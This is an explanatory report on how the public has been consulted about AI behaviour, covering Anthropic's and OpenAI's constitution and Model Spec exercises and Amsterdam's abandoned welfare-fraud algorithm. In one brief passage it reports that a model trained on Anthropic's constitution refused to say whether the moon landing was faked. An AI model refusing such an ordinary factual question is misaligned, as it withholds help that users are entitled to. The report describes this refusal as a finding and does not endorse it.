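About half of the concepts in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity, asking for unbiased answers that cover all sides of an issue. It also asked for answers that are easy to understand and for a chatbot that adapts to people with disabilities. More than half of its principles encourage good behaviour, such as being friendly, whereas Anthropic's concentrated on discouraging bad behaviour. The company had drawn on published sources such as the UN's Universal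 Declaration of Human Rights, while participants mostly used their own words, although one principle closely follows a law for robots by the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov.

The researchers then trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the data and the number of training steps.

| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
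| Correct answers on a broad knowledge test (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| Correct answers to school mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo score) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness (Elo score) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The Elo scores come from people who chatted with two models at once and chose the better response. An older Anthropic model is set at zero. A model with a 22-point lead wins about 53% of comparisons, so raters found little difference in harmlessness, though the gap was only just statistically significant. Huang and colleagues call this measure "harmlessness" in their text but "harmfulness" in their table, which makes it less certain which model raters found less harmful.

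The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias in all nine areas of a test of social stereotypes. The reduction was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public's interest in accessibility. But the researchers trained only one model of each kind, so chance differences in training may explain part of the result.

Surprisingly, in a test of political opinions, the model trained on the public's principles reflected Americans' views slightly less well than the other model. The gap was two to three percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think that this model declined to give an opinion more often because the public's principles included impartiality. If so, people with political opinions of their own had asked for a chatbot that stays out of politics, and a developer who copied their opinions into a model would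 not have given them what they wanted.

The same model answered questions of fact more fully. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained at length why scientists are sure it was real, while the model trained on Anthropic's constitution refused to answer. The researchers chose such questions to bring out differences between the models, so these examples don't show how often they would differ in ordinary use.

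None of this measures how closely the models followed their constitutions. Huang and colleagues had no method for measuring it, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers had still not studied how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle.

The public's constitution as a whole remained an experiment, but the research had a small effect on a product. According to Anthropic's model card for Claude 3, released in March 2024, the company took a principle about respecting disability rights from this research and added it to Claude's constitution.

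### Communities discuss sample answers

People on Polis voted on statements without seeing how a chatbot might apply them. Huang and colleagues suggest that future participants see examples of a model's behaviour and have a chance to deliberate. STELA, a method that Bergman, Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2024, includes both. The researchers had members of four historically under-represented groups in the United States discuss answers written by language models, then developed rules from what they said.

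An invented example shows why the sample answers help. A user asks what to do about an eviction notice. One answer recommends hiring a lawyer, and another explains the deadlines and mentions free legal aid. A participant prefers the second because the user may not be able to afford a lawyer. The facilitator asks whether this also applies to medical questions, and others describe being told to "see a specialist" they could not afford. The researchers might then write a rule that chatbots should mention free or cheap options when they recommend professional help. Few people would think of this rule if a website asked them how an AI should behave, and a developer would not know to add it from an instruction to "be helpful".

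Sample answers serve the same purpose as the value scenarios in the COPD workshops and give the organisers similar influence. A few discussion groups can reveal a concern that a national vote would miss, but they cannot establish how widely the public shares it. STELA shows how to obtain more specific rules, but not how they would affect a chatbot, because the researchers did not train a model on them.

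### OpenAI compares people's judgements with its Model Spec

OpenAI collected views on sample answers from a large number of people. Its pilot studies, which asked about 1,000 people for their views, influenced some of the changes announced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a fuller exercise that followed, with about 1,000 participants in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

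OpenAI selected prompts for which people might disagree about the best answer. One of them, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Collective Alignment*, is a request for a "steamy novella" about a honeymoon on Santorini. Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranking four possible answers to each and explaining the ranking. Participants also scored a list of criteria for a good answer and wrote some of their own.

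Participants did not read the Model Spec. For comparison, OpenAI gave the Spec to its model GPT-5 Thinking and had it rank the same answers according to the text. Participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

If OpenAI calculated the 80% agreement by comparing pairs of answers, random rankings would already agree 50% of the time. The ranking model had also learned from data about human preferences before it saw the Spec, and OpenAI admits that this probably affected how the model interpreted the text. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that earlier training. Researchers could check this by having the same model rank the answers without the Spec and measuring how far agreement falls.

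OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into new rules. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed changes to the Spec, and kept those that brought the rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read participants' responses and proposed changes, and a model then checked whether people's written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, for example that people would want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, but a researcher cannot read the responses of a million participants.

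OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. Its report divides them into changes of principle and clarifications, where the Spec was already meant to do what people wanted but was worded unclearly. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) reproduces one adopted clarification. The old text allowed "general persuasive political content" that did not manipulate particular people or groups. The new text allows political content for a broad audience under the same condition, and adds that this applies even if the content is about a specific politician, party or campaign, such as a speech in favour of a named candidate.

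Two other proposals had considerable support but did not get through:

- **Political content tailored to particular people.** Many participants wanted the chatbot to produce more of this. OpenAI refused because of the risk that someone could use it to target large numbers of voters individually.
- **Erotica for consenting adults.** A large share of participants wanted this, and OpenAI had already intended to allow it. The company put it off because it needed more research and product work on safeguards.

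There is a good argument for refusing the first proposal. A participant who ranks four answers to one request is judging what one user should get, and has no reason to think about a campaign that sends a different message to each of a million voters. OpenAI points out that participants did not weigh such effects, and that they judged erotica without considering child safety. The COPD participants had also focused on the patient in front of them and set aside the others waiting for an appointment.

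OpenAI could have explained the risk to participants and asked them again, but it didn't show them the final proposals. They might have agreed with the refusal, or they might have wanted a narrower ban. OpenAI also reports changes to the text of the Spec without measuring whether its models' answers changed as a result.

### Who shaped the documents of 2026

OpenAI continued to develop the method. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released a dataset that combines contested prompts with explicit criteria for judging the answers, so others can see which answer a crowd preferred and why. Scores based on these criteria could predict rankings that the researchers had not used to create them. In *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI said it was investing in public feedback of this kind.

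The public's influence is harder to find in the next major revision. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. A summary of the announcement, Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), mentions no public consultation on these values, only that OpenAI will keep improving the Spec as it learns from research, use and feedback. OpenAI may have consulted the public without mentioning it, and changes from 2025 may survive in the detailed rules.

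Some of the revisions concern values, and the public might well have had opinions on them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compares the new text with the old and notes that OpenAI removed sections telling the model to love humanity and be curious. The company described such deletions as retiring style guidance, but Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity is not a style. The thousand people who ranked answers about politics could have considered that question just as easily.

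When Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, it reported asking outside experts and earlier Claude models for feedback, but did not describe a public vote like the one in 2023. Experts in ethics or law can find contradictions in a long document that participants on Polis would have no time to read. But as with the skin-lesion classifier, a company cannot learn what other people want from the experts' knowledge of their field.

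### Instructions that users cannot see

The company that runs a chatbot with a published constitution can also give it a system prompt. The model receives these instructions before the user's first message, and they take priority over what the user writes. Most companies keep their system prompts secret. Companies can also change them at any time without retraining the model, so a rule that the public helped to write could quickly lose much of its effect.

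*Who Controls the Conversation* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) gives examples of how quickly companies can change a chatbot's system prompt. In July 2025, xAI changed the instructions for its chatbot Grok several times in a week, deleting and adding lines about political correctness and about whose opinions Grok should follow. Over several months, Anthropic's instructions for Claude went from permitting some creative writing with sexual or violent themes to ruling out graphic versions. OpenAI had asked the public about a very similar question, but companies can change a system prompt without consultation.

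Neumann and colleagues collected 1,309 of these prompts, some published by companies and others extracted or shared by users. They sorted the contents into seven topics, including the AI's role, communication style, safety and values. They then showed real examples to 109 people and asked them to choose, from a list of 13, the values that should guide the design of such prompts. People most often chose privacy, freedom from bias, human welfare and accountability.

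Participants thought system prompts could both reduce bias and cause it. One thought technologists tend to share the values of "a few urban centers" rather than those of the people who use their products.

Most participants (89%) wanted some transparency about system prompts, although 73% accepted that publishing them could create security risks. While 27% wanted to see the full text, 23% preferred a summary. Most (79%) also liked the idea of having some control over the prompts, but only 8% wanted to edit them without restriction. More people preferred to set a few preferences or choose between ready-made options.

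A product team could use these answers to design, for example, a settings page with a summary of the current instructions and a notice when they change. The answers come from a small group in which 44% used AI at least daily, so occasional users may want something else. The survey also had no connection to a company's decisions. It does show that people can have useful opinions about a part of a chatbot they normally don't see, once someone explains it.

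### Can the public shape a model meant for everything?

Because the COPD participants knew the illness and what the app was for, they could discuss when a breathless patient should see a doctor. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (Suresh and colleagues, 2024) argues that a foundation model (a large model that others can adapt for many purposes) gives participants no comparable context. It has no particular setting, and its developers want it to work for an unlimited range of future tasks. Large technology companies control it, and they are not accountable to any one community.

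The results on Polis support the point about settings. Participants agreed on most statements, which Huang and colleagues see as a sign that the public has common ground across political divisions. But it is easy to agree that a chatbot should be honest, friendly and respectful. People start to disagree when an honest answer would be unfriendly, and participants did not vote on such cases. Mowshowitz similarly remarks that few people would object to any of OpenAI's five values, yet the values often conflict.

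*C3AI* describes an earlier experiment in which a few broad principles about what is good for humanity produced a fairly harmless chatbot, but specific principles were better for steering its behaviour in detail. If the public supplies only broad principles, the company will therefore decide much of the detail. Asking people about examples, as STELA and OpenAI's study did, reduces this problem. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) proposes generating a constitution from people's values and the reasons they give for their preferences, which might also help.

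More specific questions would not give participants the authority to decide, which they lacked in all three projects. The organisers chose the questions and wrote the final rules. OpenAI also acknowledges that the higher a rule ranks in its Spec's order of authority, the less likely the company is to adopt a public proposal about it. Neither users nor developers can override the highest rules. The public therefore has the best chance of changing defaults, many of which individual users can already change for themselves.

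Another danger is that a company will use a survey to claim public approval for decisions it made itself. Huang and colleagues worry about invoking "democratic legitimacy" in this way, and about drawing attention away from how AI companies are governed. OpenAI doubts that a largely automated process can provide enough legitimacy, because people may find such a process hard to understand.

One argument for public input is that most people never change a chatbot's defaults, so even a modest improvement to them can reach many users. Someone has to write these rules anyway, and *Positive Alignment* (2026) favours methods that make a constitution reflect the judgement of a wider community instead of a small team of engineers. Huang and colleagues cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel's argument that people may accept principles they disagree with if the procedure for choosing them was fair.

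The strongest practical argument for these exercises may be that they leave a record. Anthropic's researchers and OpenAI both released their data, so anyone can compare what participants wanted with what the company did. Without the 2025 study, outsiders would not know that many people favoured tailored political content and that OpenAI overruled them. They can now judge its reasons. This gives the public some influence even when a company rejects its proposals, as long as the company keeps asking and publishing the answers. The October 2026 announcement did not allow outsiders to make such a comparison for the five values.

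Suresh and colleagues would move much of the participation to a level between the general model and the single product. People who know a field such as medicine, journalism or finance would agree on rules and shared tools that all developers in that field could use. Patients and doctors could decide, for instance, how any health chatbot should respond to someone who describes chest pain. They could discuss real cases, as the COPD groups did, and would not have to start again for every app. But a developer who applied these rules in an app based on OpenAI's model would still have to stay within OpenAI's limits, which the patients and doctors would not have helped set.

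## Amsterdam's welfare check: the people consulted advised the city to stop

Anthropic and OpenAI asked the public how a chatbot should behave, but not whether to build one. Amsterdam consulted welfare recipients and their advocates about an algorithm for checking benefit applications, and they advised the city to drop it. The city instead changed the algorithm, tried it on real applicants, and abandoned it 20 months after receiving the advice.

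Normally, a caseworker reads each welfare application and passes suspicious ones to the city's enforcement staff, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center article *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing Slimme Check ("Smart Check") to take over the caseworkers' first screening. It wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of its investigations, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. It also expected to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection, since those who receive benefits by mistake may have to pay them back.

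The team trained an explainable boosting machine on 3,400 past investigations. This type of model lets staff see how much each characteristic adds to a score. Slimme Check used 15 characteristics, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses, and flagged applications that scored above 0.56. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public description of the system in its Algorithm Register, one employee checked whether a flagged application deserved an investigation, another carried it out, and a third decided on the benefit.

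### What the Participation Council advised

The Participation Council advised Amsterdam's executive on welfare and employment. The ordinance that governed it, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2015), allowed up to 15 members and reserved at least a third of the seats for individual clients of these services. The other seats were for organisations that represent clients, including trade unions. The council could give advice whether or not anyone had asked. The executive had to consider this advice when making a decision, but did not have to follow it.

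In the city's own account of the project, Openresearch.amsterdam describes an in-depth presentation at the end of 2021. The Slimme Check team explained the algorithm's purpose, its data and variables, the analysis of bias, and how staff would work with it, then took questions. Anke van der Vliet, a council member who had campaigned for women on welfare since the 1970s, told the journalists that everyone was against the plan. Two more meetings did not change members' minds. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop, on three grounds:

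1. Variables such as year of birth made the algorithm discriminatory, because it treated an applicant's age as a sign of possible fraud.
2. Processing personal data in this way was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.
3. The city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

The team addressed the complaint about year of birth by leaving out age. It also removed other variables that might lead to discrimination, and took more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly.

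Changing the variables could not settle the dispute about proportionality, the last step of the FRAIA's legal test. The city, which had carried out a FRAIA, listed proportionality in the register as an advantage of Slimme Check because better screening would mean fewer needless investigations. It was comparing the algorithm with its caseworkers. The council compared the intrusion into applicants' privacy with the small amount of fraud that the algorithm might uncover. Both comparisons are reasonable, but they lead to opposite conclusions.

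The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council stopped taking part, and the city went on to test the model.

### Turning fairness into a formula

*The Fairness Handbook*, published by the City of Amsterdam in May 2022, warns that removing a sensitive variable often does not remove the bias. Slimme Check used neither nationality nor postcodes, but when the team tested the first model that same month, it was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one.

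There are several ways to compare how a model treats two groups. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the first model:

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group (statistical parity compares these) | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group (false positive share) | 17.68% | 13.70% |
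| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigating (false positive rate) | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged (false discovery rate) | 33.33% | 39.60% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants in every row except the last, where it looks biased against Dutch applicants. The last row differs because it counts only the people the model flagged. Out of 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, the model flagged 530, of whom 177 did not need investigating. Out of 1,000 Dutch applicants, it flagged 346, of whom 137 did not need investigating. More non-Dutch applicants faced a needless investigation, but they were a smaller share of those flagged in their group (33%, compared with 40% for Dutch applicants).

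Three of the measures are linked by a simple formula:

false positive share = share flagged × false discovery rate.

Multiplying the share of applicants flagged by the false discovery rate (the share of flags that were wrong) gives the false positive share, which is 0.5304 × 0.3333 ≈ 0.177 for non-Dutch applicants and 0.3458 × 0.3960 ≈ 0.137 for Dutch applicants. If the city made the false positive share equal for both groups but the model still flagged a larger share of non-Dutch applicants, their false discovery rate would have to be lower than that of Dutch applicants. If all three measures were equal, the model would miss more cases in the group that has more of them. The published rates imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in this data needed investigating, compared with 47% of the Dutch ones. Caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, so the data was probably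 not typical of all applicants.

The city chose the false positive share, reasoning that a needless investigation harms the person investigated, so different groups should bear this burden equally. It rejected the false discovery rate because that measure concerns the efficiency of the model's predictions more than their overall effect on vulnerable groups. The figures support this decision. If the model still correctly flagged 209 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants but wrongly flagged only 104 instead of 137, the false discovery rates would be equal. The model would then count as fair by that measure, even though it wrongly flagged 177 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants and the gap between the two groups had widened.

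But the city's measure can also hide unequal treatment. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 150 of every 1,000 applicants in each group. In the same data, about 403 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants and 530 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants did not need investigating. The model would therefore flag 37% of the non-Dutch applicants who did not need investigating, compared with 28% of the Dutch applicants who did not.

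City data scientists used the false positive rate, which would reveal this difference, for another model, which looks for illegal holiday rentals. They explain in an article on Openresearch.amsterdam that they, too, wanted to spare people needless investigations. They chose the measure with "stakeholders", by which they meant the department that would use the model. The same value led to two different formulas within one city.

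The Participation Council heard about the bias analysis in 2021, but neither the city nor the journalists report that anyone asked its members to choose a measure of bias. They would have been good people to ask, since choosing a measure means judging which unfairness is worse. But they would first have needed the measures explained in numbers of people, since few could judge a "false discovery rate" by its name.

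All these measures also depend on someone deciding which applications deserved an investigation. The city admitted that its labels were partly subjective. If staff wrongly labelled a migrant's application as suspicious and the model agreed, the flag would count as correct, and none of the measures could reveal the mistake.

### Removing one bias and finding another

To reduce the bias, the team gave some past cases more weight than others when it trained the model. In an invented example, 20 of 50 past applicants with a Western nationality deserved an investigation, as did 30 of 50 with a non-Western nationality. The software can count each of the 20 as 1.25 people and each of the 30 as 0.83, so that each group contributes 25. It makes the opposite adjustment for people who did not deserve an investigation. The model is then less likely to treat characteristics common among non-Western applicants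 as warning signs.

The method worked on the test data, where the model then wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants, and of Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. Internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in the false discovery rate grew substantially, as the formula predicts.

The team had corrected only for nationality. The first model was already more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than people without children, and Lighthouse Reports found the reweighting widened this gap. A city spokesperson said the bias analysis had not covered whether applicants had children. The council included a member who had spent decades campaigning for women on welfare, so it might well have suggested checking parents as a group.

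Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that correcting for bias on one characteristic does not correct for bias on combinations of characteristics. The model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. Bias is harder to detect in these smaller groups because there are fewer people to compare.

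The city then piloted the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications, and the bias returned in reverse. The first model had been more likely to wrongly flag men and non-Dutch applicants, but the reweighted model was more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants. Caseworkers had shown the same pattern when the city tested their decisions.

### Two accounts of the pilot

The city and Lighthouse Reports describe the results differently:

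| | City's account | Lighthouse Reports' account |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | April to August 2023 | June to August 2023 |
| Performance | Apparently better than the old method, with fewer false positives | More investigations, with almost the same chance of finding an application that deserved one |
| Bias | Inconclusive | Women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones |

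The two accounts of performance are hard to reconcile, because more investigations at the same accuracy must produce more false positives. If caseworkers investigate 100 people and find nothing in half the cases, they investigate 50 people needlessly. If a model sends 130 people to be investigated with the same success rate, that number rises to 65. The city may have meant the percentage of false positives rather than the number, since one aim of the pilot was to reduce that percentage, or it may have compared different periods.

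Lighthouse Reports' version is better supported because it published its data and code, while the city's account gives no figures. But the data came from the city, which ran the tests itself because privacy law did not allow it to share individual records. The city also could not exactly reproduce all of its earlier results. Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold of 0.56 was too low. More than half the cases in the training data had deserved an investigation, so the model greatly overestimated how common such cases were among ordinary applicants. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of investigations, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

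The two verdicts on bias may both be right. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 55 women and 45 men in the pilot, from equally large groups. Women would then have been 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, but an unbiased model would produce a gap at least this large by chance more than a third of the time. With only 1,600 applications, the city could measure a difference and still be unable to tell whether the model was biased.

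The dates are also uncertain. The Algorithm Register gives April to July. According to the Pulitzer Center article, the pilot began with a limited set of applications that a caseworker also assessed, but according to Lighthouse Reports, the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening. An early phase with both and a later phase with only the model would explain these differences, but none of the accounts describes two phases.

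### Why the city gave up

In early November 2023, de Zwart, by then a researcher at the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences, recommended that the city stop. He argued that the algorithm would inevitably risk automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown that it was useful or necessary enough to justify this risk. The Participation Council had raised much the same objections in March 2022.

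Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the project later that month because the city could not be certain that the algorithm did not discriminate. Team members had wanted about 12 more months to improve it. On 17 April 2024 the city council agreed with his decision. The city roughly estimated that the project had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

The bias remained after the city stopped using the algorithm, because it went back to its caseworkers, who had been more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Slimme Check, complained that this was "a bit like no decision", because many of the objections to the model also apply to people. This is a good argument for examining the caseworkers' decisions, but it does not show that the city should have kept the model. According to Lighthouse Reports' figures,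 the model was no fairer than the caseworkers in the pilot and led to more investigations.

In a draft letter to the city council, apparently from mid-2024, the alderman announced a trial of random checks alongside those prompted by suspicion (Gemeente Amsterdam, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*). Random checks can show how common errors are among people nobody suspects. The city's training data lacked this information because it covered only people staff had already chosen to investigate.

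### Advice without a veto

The city concludes in its account that citizen participation played a "crucial role" in developing Slimme Check. The council identified variables that might discriminate, and the team removed them before the pilot. On this view, the consultation worked because it improved the model.

Council members did not want a better fraud detector. According to van der Vliet, they had opposed a pilot partly because the computer system might discriminate. She was not surprised to hear that caseworkers were biased too, since the council had always said so. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with benefits that did not keep up with the cost of living, the burden of reporting every change in circumstances, and the distrust recipients faced. De Zwart suggested an algorithm to look for people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

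In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on US urban renewal programmes, ranked forms of participation by how much power citizens gain. Her ladder has eight rungs:

| Rungs, from the bottom | What citizens can do |
|---|---|
| Manipulation, therapy | Nothing that affects the decision; officials try to win them over or correct their attitudes |
| Informing, consultation, placation | Learn about plans and give opinions or advice, while officials keep the right to decide |
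| Partnership, delegated power, citizen control | Negotiate as partners, hold most of the authority over a plan, or run a programme themselves |

Arnstein calls the middle three rungs tokenism. The Participation Council belongs on the highest of the three, placation. It had permanent seats and a legal right to have its advice considered, which a single survey or public meeting would not provide. But the executive could overrule it. A veto would have put it two rungs higher, at delegated power.

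The ladder ranks people's authority, not the effect of their advice. The council got the variables changed even though it had no power to insist. It is less clear whether the council also helped end the project. The alderman's reasons resembled the council's, but by then he also had the pilot's results and de Zwart's recommendation. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with enormous bias, and that other parties would have been right to criticise him. The council's advice may have made such criticism more likely, but nobody has shown that it changed his decision.

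A city can benefit from asking for advice even if it ignores the answer. In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2022) warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation involves people to make a project look fair or democratic but gives them little power over it. They distinguish consultation from participation as justice, which requires lasting relationships and a real shift in power.

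The charge fits Amsterdam only in part. The city published the council's advice to stop, along with its reasons, and gave journalists the model's code and much of its documentation. But the phrase "crucial role" gives the council credit for developing a system it had rejected. The city's entry in the Algorithm Register lists the impact assessments and the expected benefits but does not mention the council's advice. A version last changed in September 2025 still described the model as fairer and more accurate than staff, two years after the pilot had cast doubt on both claims.

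The timing also limited what the council could achieve. The 2015 ordinance was meant to let members advise at an early stage, but the team had been working on Slimme Check for about two years before presenting it. By then Slimme Check had a purpose, data and a list of variables to discuss. At a meeting in 2019, the city and the council could have started with the needless investigations they both wanted to reduce, and compared an algorithm with other solutions.

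Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the whole council would ever have supported the idea, because its members felt too strongly about the benefits system. He joined after the reweighting, so his opinion doesn't show what the original team expected in 2021. If the team shared his doubt, it could only have expected the consultation to improve details. The members' strong feelings were no reason to discount their advice, because in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal the authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, whom an algorithm had helped to select.

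There are reasons not to give such a council a veto. Amsterdam's roughly 35,000 welfare recipients did not elect the council's members. The executive appointed them, usually on the council's own nomination. Other residents also have an interest in how the city spends public money. Elected politicians have a stronger claim to make the final decision, but they had little chance to do so here. The city told them about the project only in March 2023, a year after the council gave its advice and in the month the pilot was due to begin. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the city council, felt that the executive was informing them instead of asking for a vote.

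As a compromise, advice to stop could suspend a project until the elected assembly votes on it. The executive would have to answer each of the advisers' objections in public before the vote. Under this rule, Amsterdam's politicians would have debated Slimme Check in the spring of 2022, before it affected any applicants. They might still have approved a pilot, but the third objection, about democratic control, would have been much weaker.

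Amsterdam has not adopted this rule. The city council abolished the Participation Council in January 2024, after an evaluation found that the system was not working properly, according to Gemeente Amsterdam's *Intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024). The decision does not mention Slimme Check, but it left the advisers without a council when politicians decided the algorithm's future that April.

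A new Advisory Council replaced the Participation Council under Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025). It has 6 to 12 members and more support from city staff, but as before, the executive must consider the council's advice and may reject it. Former members of the Participation Council cannot join, because the city wants to give other people a turn. In October 2025 an amendment, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Wijziging van de Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025), opened membership to former clients, professionals and volunteers with relevant experience. It also set a target of at least six members who are clients or represent a client organisation. All six could be representatives of organisations, so the rules no longer reserve any seats for people who receive welfare themselves.

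## How often companies involve the people affected, and what stops them

Researchers, public bodies and a few large AI companies ran most of the value workshops that have been published. Other companies rarely publish how they choose a product's values, and nobody seems to have counted how many hold such workshops. The best evidence comes from *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025), in which Kallina, Bohné and Singh surveyed 130 people who develop AI commercially about whom they involve, when and why. They then interviewed ten of the respondents for about an hour each.

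### What involvement is meant to achieve

Kallina and colleagues wanted to compare companies' practice with what advocates of responsible AI hope for. They therefore analysed 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including the OECD, the United Nations and Amnesty International. They left out companies' own guidance because commercial interests might have shaped it. The documents expect five benefits from involving stakeholders:

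| Expected benefit | What it means | Organisations that expect it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared decision power | People affected help decide which systems to build and for what purpose | 26 |
| Knowledge of the setting | Developers learn how people live and work where the system will operate, and what a principle such as fairness requires there | 26 |
| Better anticipation of risks | People with different experiences foresee different harms | 22 |
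| Public understanding and trust | Outsiders can see how a system came about and what it can do | 16 |
| Public scrutiny | Outsiders can audit the system and report harm after launch | 15 |

Sharing decision-making power is the most demanding way for a company to involve the people affected. A team can learn about a setting or a risk from other people and still make every decision itself.

### Whom companies consult, and when

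Respondents answered most questions about a real system they had worked on rather than about their ideals. Their most common reasons for involving stakeholders were to understand people's needs (58%), understand their concerns (52%), make the system easier to use (48%) and meet customers' expectations (41%). Only 28% cited legal requirements, but those who did ranked them as their second most important reason. Just 11% wanted to give the people affected by the system a say.

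Among outsiders, respondents most often involved typical users (58%), followed by experts in the field (23%). They involved indirect stakeholders and the general public much less often, even though many thought their system affected them:

| Group | Respondents whose system affects this group | Respondents who involved it |
|---|---|---|
| People who do not use the system | 32% | 11% |
| The general public | 28% | 4% |

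About 42 respondents worked on systems that affect non-users, and about 14 involved non-users. Even if all 14 were among the 42, two thirds of the 42 left out people their system affects, and the true share is probably higher. Kallina and colleagues did not find that respondents were significantly more likely to involve a group they expected the system to affect. But so few respondents involved outsiders other than users and experts that the test could easily have missed a moderate difference.

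Companies mostly ask outsiders to try a prototype (42%) or test how easy a system is to use (41%). Eight of the ten interviewees confirmed that involvement came mainly at these later stages, after the system's purpose and main features were settled. A patient who tests a nearly finished version of the COPD app could point out that a button is hard to find, but would have little chance to question when the app should send people to a doctor.

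None of the interviewees had worked out a system's purpose with users or affected non-users. Nearly all said that their own managers or a client's managers had decided the purpose. Three, however, had used outsiders' views to check whether it was worth pursuing.

The people who know most about consulting others often have little influence over whom a company consults. Respondents named developers (44%), senior executives (35%) and the legal team (35%) as the main decision-makers. Only 14% named someone responsible for ethics, and 9% named user experience researchers.

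Kallina and colleagues judge that current practice does very little to share power or build public trust. It does more to help companies understand the setting and anticipate risks, but mainly for groups that matter to revenue. It aids public scrutiny only where a company needs to show that it complies with the law.

Ordinary user research is useful because customers often want a product that is safe and works well, but it fails when the people who pay for a system are not the people it can harm. For example, a company that sells tenant-screening software has a commercial reason to ask landlords what they need, but not to ask rejected applicants, who never buy anything. A stricter score that harms those applicants may even please the landlords.

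### When the answers are unwelcome

Eight of the ten interviewees said that what they learned from stakeholders could conflict with their company's commercial interests. One had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group, but said the managers were concerned only about the company's reputation and would do "a bit" if bad press threatened their numbers.

Seven interviewees also described conflicts with the beliefs of managers or colleagues, who may have staked their careers on a particular feature. "People are managing egos and careers", one explained. Consulting the public early may reveal that a senior colleague's idea is bad, which gives that colleague a reason to prefer a usability test near the end of development.

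Nearly half of the interviewees said that a main challenge was getting colleagues to act on the findings from consultations. Most saw themselves as mediators who argued for outsiders' interests within limits set by the business.

### How far to trust the survey

Kallina and colleagues recruited 99 of the 130 respondents through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research, and the rest through social networks. Prolific had no filter for AI practitioners, so the researchers selected people with related experience, such as coding or interface design, and added questions to screen out anyone who had not worked on AI. Someone who wanted the payment could still have exaggerated their experience.

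The percentages also describe individual respondents, not companies. A programmer may not know that a colleague in another department spoke to residents last year, so the survey may miss some involvement. But the invitation mentioned stakeholder involvement and probably attracted people who care about it, which would inflate the percentages. The sample was mostly male and based in the UK. The results are therefore more reliable as a ranking, with users well ahead of non-users and the public, than as estimates of how often companies involve each group.

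### Inside commercial AI laboratories

An earlier interview study had similar findings. For *Going public* (2023), Groves, Peppin and colleagues at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, interviewed nine practitioners at AI companies, ranging from start-ups to large firms, and three outside experts. When interviewees described public participation, they most often meant asking experts in a field for feedback on a product. Although many had agreed to talk because the subject interested them, most could say little about what their own company did. The researchers think this is most likely because companies do little public participation.

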